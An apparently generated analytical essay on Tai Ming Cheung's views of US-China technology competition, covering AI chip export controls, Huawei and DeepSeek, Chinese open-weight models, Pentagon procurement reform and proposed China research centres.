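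The 7 percent figure, which compares two sites rather than two countries, shows how hard it is for China to build at the largest scale with its own chips. It does not mean that China has a fourteenth of American computing power. Alan Estevez, who ran American export controls under President Biden, says in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that Chinese developers have to link up weaker chips with weaker software in more complicated ways, which takes more power and costs more.

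Chinese buyers still want American AI hardware. Popa (2026), in *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*, reports the arrest of a Californian accused of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. If the charge is true, the case shows that the export controls can be evaded and that Huawei's chips are not yet a full substitute for American ones.

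Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of only about three months suggests that the shortage of computing power has so far hurt the quality of China's best models much less than the gap between US and Chinese data centres would imply. The shortage may do more to limit how many people those models can serve and how many experiments their developers can run.

### Did the controls create the Huawei alternative?

Some Chinese AI work is now moving to Chinese chips. Tobin, in *China seeks AI independence, weakening Trump's leverage*, reports that DeepSeek for the first time optimized a new model to run on Huawei's chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* reports that by December 2026, DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Handling this traffic is inference, the work of answering users with a finished model,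 so it is not evidence that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's in training a leading model from scratch.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues in IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says US Chip Restrictions Helped Chinese AI Companies* that the controls created openings for Huawei and for Chinese AI startups. Huang wants to sell chips to China, so one would expect him to say this, but it may still be true. Estevez replies that under its Made in China 2025 plan, which dates from 2015, China set out to learn foreign technology and then take over the market. The plan shows that the ambition is older than the controls, but not that China would have pursued it as hard without them.

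In January 2026 Washington began to allow some chip exports to China on conditions. Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) describes the change as an attempt to keep the American lead in computing while letting companies serve Chinese customers. The change is also a partial test of whether the controls were the main thing driving China to make its own chips. If they were, relaxing them should have weakened that push. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that sales of Nvidia's H200 help Chinese companies make up their shortage of computing power in the short term, but do not appear to alter the push for domestic chips.

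They were writing only weeks after the change, so the test is weak, but the result is what one would expect from Cheung's account of fear. A government whose supply has been cut off once has little reason to trust that it will stay open. In April 2025 Xi called for an "independent and controllable" AI system across hardware and software, according to MERICS's *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence*. If the controls keep pushing China toward self-reliance even after they are loosened, selling it more chips gives it computing power now and does little to keep it dependent later. That weakens the case for selling, whether or not the original decision to restrict was right.

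### What the United States loses

The third premise, that American gains from the relationship are mixed, has held up less well. Cheung counted technology and knowledge but not materials, where China turned out to have strong leverage. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, writes that Beijing's export controls on rare earths "spooked" the Trump administration into a technological détente. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) describes how both governments escalated their restrictions during 2025 and then negotiated to roll them back. By the end of the year, Washington was holding off on new export controls even in response to Chinese cyberespionage. A full break might still hurt China more, but a partial one hurt the United States enough to make it retreat, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it has far less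 to lose.

American companies have also come to rely on Chinese AI. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) covers a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The chairs found that startups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, are adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because they are cheap, easy to customize and good. They call this a security risk, warn that removing the models later would take years, and want to keep them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Cheung warned in 2022 that Americans might one day lose access to the best Chinese phones. If Washington restricts these models, American companies will face a similar loss.

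The models also matter for Cheung's second phase. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank critical of Beijing, argues that Chinese companies promote open models to win over foreign developers who want cheap access to advanced AI. Open models give China a way into other countries' technology without treaties or alliances, which suits a country with few allies. They also blur the division Cheung expected, since a company in San Francisco can build on a Chinese model while a Chinese laboratory trains on American chips.

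But the users of Chinese models are not yet a coalition. A company that chose a Chinese model for its price can switch when a cheaper one appears, and Beijing cannot disable a copy the company has already downloaded. China's influence would grow if switching became difficult. RUSI's *DeepSeek's Disruption* predicts that China will shape AI standards if DeepSeek becomes embedded in finance, logistics and government, and the House chairs already think American companies would need years to switch.

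## What he says the United States should do

Cheung's advice to Washington focuses much more on making the United States innovative than on holding China back. At the end of the first Trump administration, Washington was trying to ban TikTok and keep Huawei out of its allies' 5G networks. Cheung (2021) said then, in *Tai Ming Cheung on the New Era of Chinese Technology and Innovation*, that the key question was what the United States was doing to improve its own ability to innovate. He thought the country was too decentralized to copy China's top-down mobilization.

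### Four weaknesses

In his July 2022 brief, Cheung described four American weaknesses. The Pentagon's buying system has become rigid and averse to risk, so it deals mostly with long-trusted contractors and has little contact with the most innovative commercial companies. The government is no longer the dominant source of research money, which gives it less influence over what companies invent. The United States was also late to take China seriously, and it has "an increasingly broken political system".

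The late start had largely stopped mattering by the time Cheung wrote. He told an interviewer the same month that China was now "front and center" in Washington. The political weakness is more serious because Congress and the federal agencies would have to carry out every reform he wants, yet it gets only one line in a table. He said in the interview that the country was "struggling to work out politically how to respond". None of the brief's remedies address this, so he is relying on a political system he considers broken to fix the other weaknesses.

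### Changing how the Pentagon buys

Cheung explained in the interview that under governed interdependence, the government provides money and says what the military wants, and the private sector works out how to deliver it. This only works with companies that want the government's business. If selling to the Pentagon is so slow and difficult that newcomers stay away, its money goes to the same few contractors, and everyone else innovates without thinking about military needs. Making it easier to sell to the Pentagon should therefore bring more companies within the government's influence.

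The brief does not specify which rules to change. Kania was a little more specific when she testified with Cheung before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2023. She called the difficulty of doing business with the Defense Department one of the greatest obstacles for American startups, and she wanted the department to have more flexible ways to buy technology that companies already sell. She also said that China's military had set up a unit in Shenzhen that works closely with companies on short timelines, much like the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit.

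It is less clear that China buys weapons better than the United States does. Cheung told the commission that the Chinese weapons development system is relatively new and lacks much of the American red tape, which might make it better suited to emerging technologies. But he also said it had inherited central planning from the Soviet Union, and he later said that much of Chinese acquisition was "still not very good". Alex Wong, the commission's vice chairman, believed that China had developed its recent fighters faster than the United States had developed the F-22 and F-35. Curriden put the Chinese timeline at about 10 to 15 years but said he could not comment on the American one. The Pentagon's failure to reach some companies is therefore a stronger argument for reform than China's supposed superiority in procurement.

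### Paying for what the market neglects

Cheung also wants to revive the partnership between government and business, which he thinks has become "increasingly stale". Many technologies now begin in civilian companies, and the military adapts them afterward, often too late. He concedes that this saves money and gives the military more to choose from. But he worries that the government will become a follower, because companies have little reason to develop things that only a military needs. He wants the government to pay for that work.

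This seems to conflict with his first remedy, because buying more from commercial companies would deepen the military's reliance on civilian technology, which he lists as a weakness. The two remedies are compatible if the government buys what companies already make well and saves its research money for what they will not make. Cheung does not list the neglected technologies, so it is hard to judge how much funding them would cost or how much of the lost influence it would recover.

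AI is a difficult case for this remedy, though Cheung did not discuss it. Private companies build the leading models for civilian customers and have good reason to keep improving them. The government could fill a gap by paying for narrower military work, such as testing how models perform against an enemy who is trying to deceive them. But this would give it little say over the general models on which the military work depends.

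### From incentives to orders

In 2026 Washington found another way to influence those models. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

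These events fit badly with Cheung's view that the US government wins companies over with incentives. Forcing a company to withdraw a product is an administrative control, and he defines the Chinese regime by such controls. OpenAI's case is in between, since the government asked and the company agreed, but a request carries more weight when the government has shown it can take a model off the market. By the standard Cheung applied to Beijing's 2021 crackdown on technology companies, the American measures of June 2026 were a step towards direct control.

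They were only a step, however. The withdrawal lasted 19 days, and both companies remain private and choose their own research, whereas China's techno-security sector is mostly state-owned. Cheung's category also describes how a state gets companies to build what it needs, but in this case Washington wanted to examine and delay products that companies had built for other customers. Washington may well go on using incentives in defence contracts while using orders to control the release of models.

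Cheung recommends reviving the partnership, and it is unclear whether the orders will make that harder. Companies that fear losing a product may keep their distance from the government, or they may cooperate more closely to avoid trouble. Outsiders have little evidence to judge by, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

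### Sharing technology with allies

Because its share of the world's research spending is shrinking, the United States can no longer afford to keep up in every important field alone, so it gains more than it used to from working with other advanced countries. Cheung says they already cooperate in 5G, quantum computing and communications. He expects stiff resistance from officials used to self-sufficiency, and he wants the whole government to coordinate its approach, replacing the "ad hoc and underdeveloped process" he saw in 2022. Cheung does not explain in the brief how better coordination would help, but it would probably help because sharing a sensitive technology needs the consent of several agencies, any of which can delay it.

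The brief is confusing about the goal of US policy. Cheung blames "techno-nationalist primacy", the American habit of developing technology at home and selling it abroad, for obstructing cooperation, but in the conclusion he lists primacy among the things Washington should revitalize. He may mean that the United States should lead a group of partners instead of merely supplying them. That would make the advice consistent, but it is a different policy from restoring the old habit.

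Even if the US government were willing, it would have to persuade its allies, and in 2021 Cheung gave 5G as an example. Australia, New Zealand and Britain had sided with the United States against Huawei, while Germany was hedging. European countries had let Huawei into their 4G networks, so excluding it from 5G would mean removing expensive equipment. Huawei's 5G equipment was also advanced and cheap, and it had few competitors. Cheung thought allies who cared mainly about the next few years had good reason to buy it. Over the longer term, he expected the United States and its partners to do better because they were stronger in more fundamental innovations.

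The example suggests that warning about security is not enough, and that the United States also needs to offer a good, affordable alternative. The same is true of AI, because cheap Chinese models are appealing.

American policy has since become less favourable to this advice. The Trump administration issued a new National Security Strategy in November 2025. Naughton (2026) writes in *The National Security Strategy* that the strategy's basic idea is that the United States should stop taking responsibility for managing the global system, and he thinks China will have found much to like in it. The new strategy puts less value on the American role in the existing order, which Cheung saw as the country's main advantage in finding partners, although a government can give up managing the system and still share technology with a few close allies.

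### Keeping a lead or staying well ahead

Cheung says that repairing parts of the system, such as acquisition, would keep the United States ahead of China, but by a shrinking margin. He says it would need "more transformative reforms" to stay well ahead.

The first level of reforms may only buy time. A gap that keeps shrinking will eventually close unless it shrinks more and more slowly, and Cheung gives no reason to expect that. He also does not say what the transformative reforms at the second level would be, so that level is more of a warning than a programme.

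His later statements hint at what he would recommend. In his April 2025 lecture, according to Snyder, he traced American strength in the Cold War to universities and companies that served both the economy and defence, and said China was now imitating this. That November he warned about cuts to research funding and the weakening of top universities. If those institutions were the source of American strength, protecting them matters more than any change to procurement rules. But that would be a return to what the United States used to do well, and in 2022 he thought staying well ahead would take more than that.

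### Two research centres

Cheung's most concrete advice is to study China better. In written testimony in April 2023, he said American defence and science circles had "very little expertise" on how China researches and builds weapons. The National Defense University, the Naval War College and the Air Force already had centres for studying China's armed forces, and he recommended a similar one inside the Pentagon's research and engineering portfolio.

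Commissioner Bob Borochoff asked what this would add. Cheung answered that the Navy's centre had concentrated expertise and greatly improved American understanding of Chinese maritime issues, while research on acquisition and industry was left to individual scholars. About a decade earlier, a Minerva research grant from the Defense Department had let him hold conferences and train younger researchers, but that money had "gone away". Kania, one example of the result he wanted, told the commission that one of her first projects as a student had been in his programme. She had gone on to advise Congress on the subject.

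Later in the hearing, Commissioner Reva Price asked the witnesses to rank their recommendations for keeping the American military edge. Cheung proposed a second centre, more open and civilian, perhaps at the Commerce Department, to work alongside the one in the Pentagon. He said a purely military view would miss much of what matters in Chinese innovation, because it happens outside the defence sector.

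He puts knowledge first because he thinks that China's rise comes from the fusion of technology, security and economic development, and that Washington cannot respond well if it looks at each separately. Curriden supported the Pentagon centre for a more practical reason. He said it could find out which foreign parts Chinese weapons still depend on, and he knew of no agency doing this. China imports some parts only because they are cheaper, and others because it cannot make them. An export ban on the first kind raises China's costs, but a ban on the second could stop production of a weapon.

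Cheung has an interest in this advice. The US Defense Department funded the research behind *Innovate to Dominate*, according to The China Project's *China is the U.S.'s techno-security bogeyman*. In 2022, he told UC San Diego that the State Department was funding his work with Naughton on Chinese innovation and industrial policy. The advice may still be right, and Curriden's example is a good argument for it.

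A bigger problem is that foreign readers are losing access to the evidence. Kania said that they could no longer use CNKI, a large database of Chinese academic and technical publications. This would hurt the civilian centre most, because the Pentagon could also use classified material. It also makes people who can learn the most from the remaining sources more valuable.

The commission did not take up either centre in the part of its 2023 annual report that draws on the hearing, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls*. It cites Cheung's book several times, but its four recommendations to Congress are different:

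- Hold hearings on merging the separate export licensing systems for weapons and dual-use goods.
- Give the committee that screens foreign investment more power to review deals that could help other countries become self-sufficient in technology.
- Set up a way to assess the security risks of electronic products imported from China.
- Ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, whether the new chip controls were working.

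The last recommendation partly resembles Cheung's. The auditors were to study China's efforts to get around the controls or make its own chips, update their findings every year, and write a public report with an optional classified annex. But the recommendation gave an existing agency a narrower question and would not train a new group of specialists. The commission's other recommendations mainly concern screening and restrictions, which is unsurprising for a hearing on export controls and investment.

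### Which AI technologies, and how far?

In the 2022 brief and the 2023 testimony, Cheung did not tell Congress which AI technologies to restrict. He wrote that one challenge for the United States was to "find ways to undermine" China's military-civil fusion, but did not suggest any. At the hearing, he left the questions about restricting AI to the other two witnesses.

In September 2023 he recorded a MERICS podcast with Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau, head of the institute's science and technology programme. They discussed science diplomacy and the importance of clarifying what falls under national security. Clearer rules would help universities and companies, but they are hard to write because AI has both civilian and military uses. CNAS describes how the United States nevertheless spent years adding controls on exports, outbound investment and sensitive personal data before the pause of 2025.

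In Cheung's 2021 discussion of 5G, the right choice depended on whether governments cared about the next few years or the longer term. That distinction could also help in deciding how strict controls on AI should be. Strict controls are easier to justify if the next few years decide the contest, because even a short delay to China is then worth a lot, while the strength of American research matters more if the contest lasts for decades. Cheung leaned towards the long view, saying that new generations of technology such as AI take 10 to 15 years to develop. That now looks too long an estimate for catching up in AI, since Chinese models had come close to the best public ones less than six years later.

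In the July 2022 interview, Cheung also said the United States and China had to work out where they would compete and find ways to cooperate, though the political rhetoric on both sides made this much harder. He named no fields for cooperation, so the remark is not evidence that he favours joint work on AI risks.
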